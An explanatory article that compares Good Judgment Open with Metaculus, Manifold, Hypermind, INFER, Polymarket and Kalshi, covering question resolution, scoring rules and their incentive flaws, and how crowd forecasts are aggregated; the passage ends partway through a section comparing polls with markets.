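# Good Judgment Open compared with Metaculus, Manifold, INFER and prediction markets

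## What Good Judgment Open and the other platforms are

Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) is a free public website where people estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result or the outbreak of a war. Once the outcome is known, the site scores its members and ranks them by accuracy. The company behind it, Good Judgment Inc, is better known for a separate group of paid professionals whom it calls Superforecasters, and readers often credit GJ Open with the Superforecasters' results. Metaculus works much like GJ Open, as did INFER until it closed in 2026. On prediction markets, people trade on what will happen, using play money on Manifold and Hypermind and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi.

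### Questions, polls and markets

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. In a typical question from early 2026, forecasters on INFER's successor site predicted whether North Korea would test a missile in February or March. People could still disagree about whether a failed launch counts, so question writers try to specify in advance what counts and who or what source will decide the answer. Deciding how a question turned out under those rules is called resolution. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) said that many questions simply cited an authoritative data source, and that staff had sole discretion over the answer.

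Small differences in wording can make two questions incomparable. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's traders put a 5% chance on the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). Kalshi's traders put a 7% chance on the WHO declaring a public-health emergency of international concern. These are different declarations, so the two groups of traders may not have disagreed.

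The North Korean question shows how a prediction poll differs from a prediction market. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* records that in mid-February 2026 one member's forecast of a test stood at 95%, against 92% for the crowd. That site was a prediction poll, so the member was not betting against anyone. In a poll, each member enters a probability, the site combines it with everyone else's into a crowd forecast, and the member gets a score after the question resolves.

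In a prediction market, the same person would buy a contract that costs, say, 92 cents and pays $1 if North Korea tests a missile and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who puts the probability of a test at 95% has a 0.95 chance of winning 8 cents and a 0.05 chance of losing 92 cents, for an expected profit of 7.6 − 4.6 = 3 cents per contract. Purchases like this push the price up and sales by doubters push it down, so people can read the price as a rough probability. *Global prediction markets, local presence* (Piché, 2026) reported that a "yes" share in Scott Gillingham's re-election as mayor of Winnipeg cost 60 cents on Kalshi, which implied about a 60% chance that he would win.

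A poll records each person's probability and often a written reason, which INFER asked for with every forecast. These records are useful to anyone who wants to train forecasters or find good ones. A market lets confident traders stake more and ignorant ones stay out, but the public mostly sees the price.

### Good Judgment Open and the Superforecasters

GJ Open grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project that was one of five teams at the start of a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later co-founded Good Judgment Inc to continue the project's work commercially. Some of the project's volunteers routinely placed in the top 2% of their peers for accuracy, according to the company's white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021),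 and became the first Superforecasters.

Talent explains only part of their success. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a summary of the project's findings, according to which the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge and were more open-minded. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and they spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. People can practise a fair amount of this, and GJ Open's first purpose is to let them do so.

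Good Judgment Open also hosts public contests. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the membership at more than 100,000 and describes how an organisation can pose questions to members, singly or as a "Challenge" with its own branded page. Good Judgment's staff help to draft the questions. The Good Judgment Open list of challenges from December 2025 includes armed conflict, world elections, the US economy, Formula 1, music awards and a "Sportsball" series. Two of the challenges carry *The Economist*'s name, one about the year ahead and one about the US Supreme Court. Members can't publish questions, but they can suggest them in a standing thread, *What forecasting questions should we ask?* (2026), which stays open until January 2027. GJ Open remains active in late 2026, with challenges scheduled to run as far as February 2027.

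Its third use is recruitment. According to Good Judgment, top performers on GJ Open, judged on "accuracy, quality, and other factors", have a chance to qualify as Superforecasters. A commenter on Bayesian's Manifold market *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* gave an unofficial account of the requirements: 100 resolved questions with good scores and helpful comments, followed by a probation. The commenter hinted at recent experience of the process.

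Forecasters who are selected join a panel of nearly 200 paid professionals, who work in teams on a private platform, mostly on clients' questions. A proprietary algorithm combines their forecasts for paying subscribers. On GJ Open, anyone can forecast, including novices, and members choose whichever questions they like. Selection and teamwork could each make the panel more accurate, so its record is weak evidence of how accurate the open crowd is.

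The similar names make it easy to confuse the Superforecasters' forecasts with those made on GJ Open. *The Economist*'s guide *The World Ahead 2026* printed forecasts by the Superforecasters on US tariffs, the war in Ukraine and the midterm elections, among other topics, according to a copy of Good Judgment's press page on Longterm Wiki. GJ Open also ran a public challenge called "The Economist: The World Ahead 2026". A reader who sees "Good Judgment's forecast" for 2026 next to the magazine's name has to check which of the two groups made it.

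### Metaculus, Manifold and Hypermind

Metaculus is the active platform most similar to GJ Open. It is a free prediction poll with a public crowd and a smaller group of selected "Pro Forecasters". Its operator is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Metaculus sells tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of its Pros, so sponsors supply part of the income and some of the questions. The hedge fund Bridgewater used a 2026 competition there to look for people who would suit its culture. Members can also draft questions, which moderators review before publication. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested every question in the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which covered US politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Those topics are a fair sample of the site's range, though science and technology have a larger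 place on Metaculus than on GJ Open. The site is still active, with an autumn cup that runs until January 1, 2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of its Pros with AI systems as recently as December 1.

On Manifold, anyone can write a question and open a market on it within minutes, so the site has many personal and whimsical markets alongside serious ones on technology and AI. Users bet with a play money called mana, and new members get 1,000 units free. Whoever writes a question normally also resolves it, so the quality of resolution depends a good deal on that person. Manifold's management says its users are unusually expert, with a significant fraction of active users working at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Jane Street, but it made this claim in a letter to investors.

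According to the same letter, from March 2025, Manifold has gone back to play money, so some older descriptions of it are out of date. The company had added "sweepstakes" markets, in which users could win a second currency redeemable for cash. It shut them down because usage was disappointing and having two currencies confused people. Sweepstakes had also been a way around federal limits on election and sports markets, and once those limits fell away, Kalshi was better placed to profit. The team, by then three people, planned to earn its income from business customers through a job board and sponsored tournaments.

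Manifold has no cash option of its own in late 2026, but it links to one. Its page *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, from November 18, 2026, offers play-money trading on the AI company's value and a button for trading the same thing with real money on MNX, a separate exchange for AI-related assets. Two of Manifold's co-founders started MNX in autumn 2025, and it had raised $6.4 million by June 2026, Digital Today reported.

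Hypermind has run a public prediction market since May 2014 that is free to enter and uses only play money. Every trader starts with the same amount and gets no refill, so poor forecasters lose influence and good ones gain it. The best traders share yearly prizes of a few thousand euros, and the company had paid out €72,000 by July 2026 on the markets it reviewed in Hypermind (2026). About 70% of its questions concern politics and geopolitics and another 21% economics, and they often run for many months or years. Its subject matter is therefore closer to GJ Open's core than that of any other market covered here. Hypermind chooses the questions and funds the prizes. The market is still open, but Hypermind's 2026 account of its operations includes no separate public contests, and it is unclear whether the company still holds any.

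Hypermind has a commercial interest in the idea that play money is enough. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) argues this on the company's behalf and attacks the big real-money exchanges over suspected insider trading on military operations and manipulated temperature readings.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

Those two exchanges are far larger than everything else in this comparison. In August 2026 they accounted for $13.87 billion of a month's $14.87 billion in trading on 40 prediction market venues, or 93.3%, according to figures in The Defiant's *Two prediction markets shut down hours apart*. The money comes from people who want to profit or be entertained, and most of it is bet on questions unlike those on GJ Open. Trading volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how informative either exchange is about geopolitics.

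Kalshi, with 75.7% of that month's volume, is a federally regulated US exchange. Its chief executive is Tarek Mansour, and investors last valued it at $22 billion. It lists its own contracts and earns fees from traders. Kalshi began with politics and short-term economics, then moved heavily into sport, which makes up an estimated 75–90% of its current volume, according to reports that Hypermind cites. Fortune's *Predictions* reported that the company was cracking down on insider trading in August 2026.

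Polymarket developed outside the United States, using cryptocurrency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, this left it free to concentrate on geopolitics while Kalshi was mostly limited to sports, though Polymarket has since been moving onshore and may have to give up some of that freedom. Hypermind puts Polymarket's mix at roughly 40% sport, 30% politics and 20% short-term bets on cryptocurrencies. Polymarket's best-known backer is Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, which has invested $1.6 billion. Polymarket's staff decide which markets to list, and users can propose them.

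Both exchanges are active, but access depends on where a person lives. In Canada, Piché described bets on the Winnipeg race as illegal, even as traders put $15,335 on Gillingham at Polymarket. Three months earlier, the Canadian financial firm Wealthsimple had announced that it would start offering prediction market trading (Deschamps, 2026, *What prediction market trading is and why it's gaining popularity*).

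### INFER, from Foretell to closure

INFER had the clearest public purpose of these platforms, and it is the only one that has closed. It began in early 2020 as Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. On January 31, 2022, by which time more than 2,000 people had forecast on the site, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced its move to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. The company Cultivate Labs ran the site with the laboratory, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded it with a grant. US government policymakers were to define the questions, at first mostly on science and technology.

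In February 2024 the programme passed to RAND, a policy research organisation, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). Cultivate Labs stayed on. RAND's own analysts now forecast alongside the public, and its research teams brought questions from their projects on Russian disinformation before the German elections, China's ability to build chip-making tools, and security in Africa. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, from people in 66 countries. INFER, too, had a select group within its open crowd. The overview described 50 Pro Forecasters, and RAND's *Hear from Pro Forecasters* says the programme paid them.

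The site is now a read-only archive. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, it covers 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales over seven seasons. The programme published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Some of the other 111 were presumably still open when the platform shut. Visitors can look up the accuracy rankings and see how the crowd forecast changed on each scored question.

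RAND appears not to have published a date or a reason for the closure, and the archive contains neither. Members were still forecasting in mid-February 2026, on questions due to end in April, so the closure came between mid-February and early December.

### The platforms side by side

| Platform | Operator | Format | Main reward | Question writers | Main topics | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
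| GJ Open | Good Judgment Inc | Prediction poll | Rank; a route to the Superforecaster panel | Staff and sponsors; members suggest | Geopolitics, economics, elections, sport | Active |
| Metaculus | Metaculus, a public benefit corporation | Prediction poll | Rank; tournament prizes | Staff, sponsors and members, after review | Science, technology, AI, politics | Active |
| INFER | CSET, then University of Maryland, then RAND | Prediction poll | Rank; pay for Pros | Staff, with policymakers and researchers | Technology and security policy | Closed in 2026; archive only |
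| Manifold | Manifold | Play-money market | Mana and standing | Any member | Technology, AI, anything else | Active; no cash option on the site |
| Hypermind | Hypermind | Play-money market | Yearly cash prizes | Staff | Politics, geopolitics, economics | Active; separate contests unclear |
| Polymarket | Polymarket | Real-money market | Trading profit | Staff; users suggest | Sport, politics, cryptocurrency | Active; moving onshore |
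| Kalshi | Kalshi | Real-money market | Trading profit | Staff | Mostly sport | Active; largest by volume |

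## Scoring and incentives: what each platform rewards

GJ Open, Metaculus and INFER have rewarded most of their members with a rank, so the ranking formula determines which forecasts members have an incentive to enter. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely should get the best score by entering 80%. Most of the formulas below meet that standard, but GJ Open's did not in 2021. On some questions, a member who thought an event was 10% likely would have done best to enter 74%.

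### The Brier score, and how GJ Open uses it

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines the Brier score as (f − o)², the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With this formula, scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. GJ Open's software adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles these scores to 0.08 and 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2.

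The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p and enters r, the expected score on the 0–1 version is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Its slope, 2(r − p), is zero only where r equals p. Kalshi has published a similar derivation for its traders. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one in which the score is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the question is whether a die will land on six, a forecast of 5% scores 0.80 on average and the honest forecast of 17% scores only 0.72, so forecasters score better by exaggerating.

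GJ Open's main measure is the relative Brier score. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula used in the site's Cultivate Labs software. Each day, the site calculates a Brier score for every member with a standing forecast, and a forecast stands until the member changes it. It subtracts the median of that day's scores from each one. For each member, it averages these differences over the days they had a forecast, then multiplies the average by their participation rate, which is the share of the question's days on which they had one. A negative result means the member did better than the crowd.

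Suppose the crowd's median stays at 70%. An 80% forecast that stands throughout gets 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10 if the event happens and 1.28 − 0.98 = +0.30 if it doesn't. Both scores halve if the member enters the forecast halfway through. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, wrote that users' most frequent complaints include that the system punishes misses more than it rewards hits. In this example, the penalty for a miss is three times the reward for a hit. But if events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time, the forecaster has four hits for every miss and comes out ahead by an average of 0.02 per question.

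The participation weighting rewards people for being right early, but it also penalizes them for being wrong early. Schuler and colleagues objected to that penalty. In their example, two people put 25% on an event that happens, one two days ahead and the other one day ahead. The earlier forecaster gets a worse score (+0.50, compared with +0.25) despite having less information.

INFER used the same measure but ranked people by their total over all questions. *Team achievements*, by the well-known forecasting team Samotsvety, lists a winning score of −3.259 for 2021, against −0.889 for the runner-up. An average couldn't be as low as −3.259, because the score on a single question can't go below −2. Totals encourage people to answer more questions, since even a small improvement on the crowd improves the total. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a critique by a GJ Open member,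 describes a similar effect on the site's challenge leaderboards in 2020 and calls the accuracy score there partly an activity score.

### Metaculus scores and trading profit

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. An 80% forecast gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. Users found it unintuitive that these scores are never positive, so Metaculus shows two rescaled versions. The Baseline score sets a 50% forecast at 0 and a perfect one at 100, which gives the 80% forecast +68 or −132. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's. If all the others say 70%, the 80% forecast gets +13 or −41.

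The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, but a forecaster who is wrong at either limit still loses 897 Baseline points, about as many as thirteen correct 80% forecasts earn. On GJ Open the worst possible Brier score is 2, so one badly overconfident forecast does less lasting damage.

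On a market, a trader who thinks an event is 80% likely can buy a contract at 70 cents and make 30 cents or lose 70, for an expected profit of 10 cents. Kelly betting, a standard way to decide how many contracts to buy, sets the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. Here it is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or a third of the trader's balance. The balance is then multiplied by 1.14 if the event happens and by 0.67 if it doesn't. The logarithms of those factors, +0.13 and −0.41, are the Peer scores above divided by 100. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the general result: a Kelly bettor's log score minus the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the growth in the bettor's bank. In this example, then, a Peer score measures how a Kelly bettor would have fared by betting against the rest of the crowd.

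The table assumes that everyone else stays at 70% and that the 80% forecast stands for the question's whole life.

| Measure | Event happens | It doesn't | Average if 80% is right | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0–1 version | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Lower |
| Brier, 0–2 version | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 | Lower |
| Relative Brier (GJ Open) | −0.10 | +0.30 | −0.02 | Lower |
| Relative Brier (INFER), added to a total | −0.10 | +0.30 | −0.02 | Lower |
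| Log score | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | Higher |
| Baseline (Metaculus) | +68 | −132 | +28 | Higher |
| Peer (Metaculus) | +13 | −41 | +3 | Higher |
| Profit on one 70-cent contract, before fees | +30 cents | −70 cents | +10 cents | Higher |

### Why 74% could beat an honest 10%

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the participation rate made the scoring rule improper on GJ Open and on Foretell, INFER's predecessor. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster enters some probability p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the remaining fifty weeks.

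If the event happens, the question closes at two weeks. The forecaster was there for all of its shortened life, so the site counts full participation, and the score is (1 − p)². If the event doesn't happen, the early forecast covers only two weeks out of 52. Its error, p², then makes up 2/52 of the final score, and the fifty weeks at 0% add no error at all. On the 0–1 version, the expected score is

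0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. An honest 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while 74% gets 0.026, less than a third as much. Subtracting the crowd's score changes nothing, because the forecaster has no control over it.

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best entry at 99.86%. Their formula gives about 88%, still far above 1%, so they seem to have entered 1% as 1. In a milder case, where an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, the best entry is 75%.

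Questions of this kind are common. A question about whether a leader will leave office or two countries will sign a deal can usually resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen pointed to a GJ Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high, as the rule would encourage. They doubted that anyone did this on purpose and thought members might learn it from their scores. One question is weak evidence, though, and crowds may overestimate political change for other reasons.

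Metaculus avoids the problem by scoring everyone zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close and counting those zeros in the average, a method it calls score truncation. In the example, the early forecast then has a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the best forecast to enter is again 10%. Members find the results odd. A 90% forecast scores +85 on the Baseline score, but if the event happens two weeks into a year-long question, the forecaster gets about +3.

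Sempere and Lawsen recommended the same repair for GJ Open. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournaments, where the other participants voted against fixing it. It also said that the Superforecasters' private platform used a proper scoring rule. The flaw therefore affected the open crowd and, through recruitment, the choice of new Superforecasters, but not the panel's own scoring. It is unclear whether GJ Open has changed its rule since 2021, so high early forecasts warrant caution on questions that only one outcome can end early.

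### Easy questions and copied forecasts

Even a proper scoring rule can't make people answer the questions that matter. Someone ranked by average Brier score does well by forecasting only near-certainties. Sempere and Lawsen calculated which questions such a forecaster should skip. A forecaster who knows that an event's probability is q expects a score of q(1 − q) on the 0–1 version. If their average so far is 0.16, they should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, despite knowing the exact probability.

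In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on these arguments, BenRoesch replied that the relative score mostly solves this, because members gain by going where they can improve on the crowd. Sempere answered with the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail by October 2020. If the crowd's forecast is 3% and a forecaster is almost sure that the dam will hold, entering 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0018. Good forecasters average about −0.05 or better, so answering would make their average worse. Yet the difference between 3% and 0% matters a great deal to people living below a dam. Adding scores instead of averaging them, as INFER did, removes the penalty for answering, but the reward is still tiny.

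BenRoesch accepted that such cases existed but said that getting people to forecast at all had been "a much, much bigger problem". As the developer, BenRoesch was in a position to know, but was also defending the company's product. The two problems overlap, because fewer people will forecast on a question if the scoring rule makes it hardly worth answering.

Scoring can also create the opposite temptation, to copy the crowd. Until late 2023 Metaculus ranked members by points that rewarded answering many questions. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the Community Prediction. Metaculus then introduced separate leaderboards for accuracy relative to other members and relative to chance.

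The Peer score still gives some reward for copying the Community Prediction, which does better than most of the members behind it and so has a positive Peer score. To counter this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. For GJ Open, Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying is rewarded, assuming that the site compares members with the crowd's average score. But the formula in Schuler and colleagues uses the median score. On a yes-or-no question, the median forecast gets the median score, so copying it earns roughly zero, the same as not forecasting, as BenRoesch also pointed out.

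Copied forecasts do some harm because people who copy rarely come back to update them, and the old forecasts slow the crowd's response to news. But a beginner who starts from the median and adjusts it a little gets practice and may improve the crowd forecast. Chris Adams, an analyst interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, thought that following the crowd was a good way to get an average forecast, and he read other people's reasoning only after making his own prediction.

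### Whether to share reasons

When rank depends on beating other members, posting a good argument in public helps rivals. Sempere and Lawsen reported in 2021 that most forecasts on GJ Open came with blank comments. Of Metaculus's top ten, one commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, and the other nine on between 0.7% and 21%. A top-ten forecaster described commenting less over time, especially where there was prize money, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". The organisers of one Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which had a $50,000 prize, eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

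INFER's members wrote far more. RAND's archive holds 183,752 of their rationales, about 91 for every 100 forecasts. INFER also ranked its members by relative accuracy, so competition alone can't explain why people wrote so little on other platforms. INFER's members most likely wrote more because it asked for a rationale with every forecast. It also gave them a reason to write good ones by telling them that shared rationales made the data more useful to policymakers. A later RAND mini tournament singled out the best rationale as well as the best accuracy score. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Metaculus percentages count questions and INFER's count forecasts, and a rationale can be a single careless line.

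BenRoesch agreed that members have a reason to keep their best information to themselves, but noted that they can't hide their probabilities. Anyone who posts a misleading argument and then forecasts the opposite reveals the deception. Sempere and Lawsen added that on GJ Open, a blank comment next to a 100% forecast from someone with a good record can suggest that the person knows something. Silence may therefore harm the crowd forecast less than it harms readers, who want to know the reasons behind the number.

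### Gambling for a rank, a prize or a title

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. A contest that rewards only the top few changes this incentive, because winning takes an unusually high score and finishing last carries no extra penalty. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a tournament with five numerical questions and 30 other players, scored by the Metaculus rule of the time. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast, and 17.3% after distorting two. In tournaments with about ten questions, the gain from distorting one forecast mostly disappeared.

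The 2020 critique, written by a GJ Open forecaster, described the same thing. It said the leaders on a single question were invariably people who had entered 0% or 100% on the first day and been lucky. Its author ranked in the top 0.1% in one set of questions and around the 60th percentile in another. The Superforecaster title is a prize of this sort, and Sempere and Lawsen gave its threshold as the top 2% and more than 100 predictions. Luck matters less over a hundred questions than over five, and Good Judgment also looks at the quality of members' contributions, which a forecaster can't fake by entering 100%.

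Organisers can reduce the temptation with a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. BenRoesch, who worried about the incentives that prizes create, said that Cultivate Labs had tried this and found it somewhat helpful. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) presents contests in which forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, and in which the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

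Metaculus has used a simpler method since March 2024. It adds up each member's Peer scores over a tournament, counting zero for any question the member skipped, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Members with a negative sum get nothing. If the only positive sums are 300, 200 and 100, those members get $900, $400 and $100 from a $1,400 pool. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question.

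Squaring the sum also leaves a small reward for gambling. A coin flip between sums of 100 and 300 gives an average square of 50,000, while a certain 200 gives 40,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, which is reasonable because one risky forecast can hardly change a total built from a hundred others. Short tournaments still give forecasters an incentive to gamble.

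### What money changes

Betting money gives people a reason to stake more when they are more confident. At a price of 70 cents, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 72% would stake about 7% of their balance, and one who believes it is 80% would stake a third. On GJ Open, both would just enter their probabilities. INFER came closest to paying for effort, because it gave its Pro Forecasters a monthly stipend. According to INFER, they had to have a strong record over time.

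Traders also consider what else they could do with their money. Suppose a contract costs 95 cents and a trader is certain that it will pay $1 in three years. The profit is about 5%, while a savings account at 4% a year would earn more than 12%, so the trader leaves the wrong price alone. Fees have a similar effect on small errors, as Sempere noted in the forum thread, so a market may leave an event at 3% even when its traders think the true figure is close to zero. This is the Three Gorges problem again, and play money doesn't remove it, because a trader with a limited balance still has to choose between markets. *Scoring Rules* lists loans to traders as one remedy, though the traders' profits then depend heavily on the return on the loan.

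Inside knowledge earns a better rank on GJ Open and cash on Polymarket or Kalshi. An insider who trades moves the price towards the truth, which helps anyone who only wants a forecast, but the insider's profit comes from the other traders. Cash rewards also give people a reason to mislead others. In 2017 Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the real-money market PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Delphi Analytica denied that it meant to move the market, but anyone who bought at 63 cents made money within hours.

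Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that a member of GJ Open or Metaculus, which are free to use, could open puppet accounts and enter bad forecasts from them to improve their own score relative to the crowd. On a real-money market, every bad forecast from a puppet account would cost its owner money.

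## From many forecasts to one number, and how accurate it is

Suppose five people forecast the same event over several months. From oldest to newest, their forecasts are 10%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The crowd forecast could be anything from 65% to 85%, depending on the formula.

| Formula | Crowd forecast | Brier score (0–1) if it happens | Brier score (0–1) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
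| Median | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Extremized mean | 72% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the newest 40% (GJ Open) | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Recency-weighted median (Metaculus) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

### How polls combine forecasts

A mean counts every forecast equally, so the lone 10% pulls it well below the other four. A median takes the middle forecast, so it would stay at 75% even if the 10% had been 1%. This protects the crowd forecast from trolls and typing mistakes, but it also ignores how sure a dissenter is, even though they may know something the others don't.

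The 10% is also the oldest forecast, and whoever entered it may not have looked at the question since. GJ Open deals with this by dropping old forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes GJ Open's crowd forecast as the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts "from each forecaster". Taken literally, that means 40% of each member's own forecasts, but the site probably keeps the newest 40% across all members, as the Good Judgment Project's algorithms did. In the example, that would be two of the five forecasts, so the site would average only the 80% and 90%.

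The crowd probabilities on Good Judgment Open are consistent with a mean of members' forecasts. *What will be the Federal Reserve's median projection for real GDP change* (2025) offered five possible answers, and at one point the crowd's probabilities were 10.2%, 21.1%, 29.9%, 33.0% and 5.8%. These add up to 100%, as means always do if each member's probabilities add up to 100%. Medians often don't, because if three members each put 80% on a different answer and 10% on the other two, every answer has a median of 10% and the total is only 30%. The site could be rescaling medians to total 100%, but a mean is the simpler explanation.

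Using the newest 40% of forecasts is a compromise. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the Good Judgment Project got its best results by using the newest 20% of forecasts for teams of ordinary forecasters and the newest 73% for Superforecasters. The best share was probably larger for Superforecasters because they left fewer stale forecasts.

Metaculus uses a median weighted by recency. Halawi and colleagues give the weight of the t-th forecast, counting from the oldest, as e^√t. Across the five people in the example, the weights rise from 2.7 to 9.4, and the weighted median, the point with half the weight on either side, is 80%. In a crowd of 100, the newest 40 forecasts have about 92% of the total weight, so Metaculus and GJ Open treat old forecasts more similarly than you would expect from their formulas. They differ more in how they treat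 outliers.

INFER started each crowd forecast as a plain mean and planned to give more weight later to members with the best track records. Halawi and colleagues found no exact formula on its website.

### Pushing the average towards 0% or 100%

Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The mean of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%.

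Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. Atanasov and colleagues give the formula as

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a sets the strength of the push. With a = 2, it turns the 70% into 84%. If both people had read the same article, 70% would already be right and a should be 1. The right value therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes the project's algorithm as taking the diversity of the pool into account.

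The project estimated *a* from earlier seasons and settled on 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for Superforecasters. The table above uses 1.5. Extremizing makes a wrong forecast worse, as the last column shows, so it helps only if the crowd is usually on the right side of 50%.

The project also gave more weight to people with better records. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. GJ Open's rule, as Halawi and colleagues describe it, includes neither step. Metaculus used both steps in a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, but it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. In March 2023 their average Brier scores were 0.120 and 0.126, respectively, on the 0–1 version of the score.

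### How markets arrive at a price

The most recent trades set a market's price, rather than a formula for averaging opinions, so the price depends heavily on who is trading and how.

On Manifold, members trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The program adjusts the price with each bet, as *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) explains. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of "yes" is then the proportion of "no" shares in the pool.

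With 100 shares of each kind in the pool, the price is 50%. If a member bets 50 mana on "yes", the program creates 50 new shares of each kind and adds them to the pool. It then gives the member enough "yes" shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 10,000. The member gets 83.3 shares at an average price of 0.60 mana. The pool now has 150 "no" shares and 66.7 "yes" shares, so the price is 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would move the price only to 52%. One careless bet can therefore distort a small market until somebody notices.

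Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, in which traders deal with each other. One trader might offer to buy 500 contracts at 69 cents and another to sell 200 at 72 cents, and no trade happens until someone accepts an offer. The published probability could be the last trade price or the midpoint of the two offers, 70.5%. The gap between the offers may be a cent on a busy contract, but it can be much wider on a quiet one, where the last trade may also be days old. The Polymarket software that Halawi and colleagues cite is for an order book, although they group Polymarket with Manifold as having an automated market maker.

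The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to trade play money on the same 147 questions, using either an order book or an automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues report average Brier scores, on the 0–2 version, of 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the market maker. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and it trailed the market maker most when a question was new. The largest contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi attract far more traders than that, so these results are mainly a reason to distrust contracts with few traders.

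### Polls against markets, and small crowds against large ones

An earlier experiment from the same project, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), compared polls with markets. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market with an order book or to a poll, where they worked alone or in teams. Over two seasons, they forecast 261 events.

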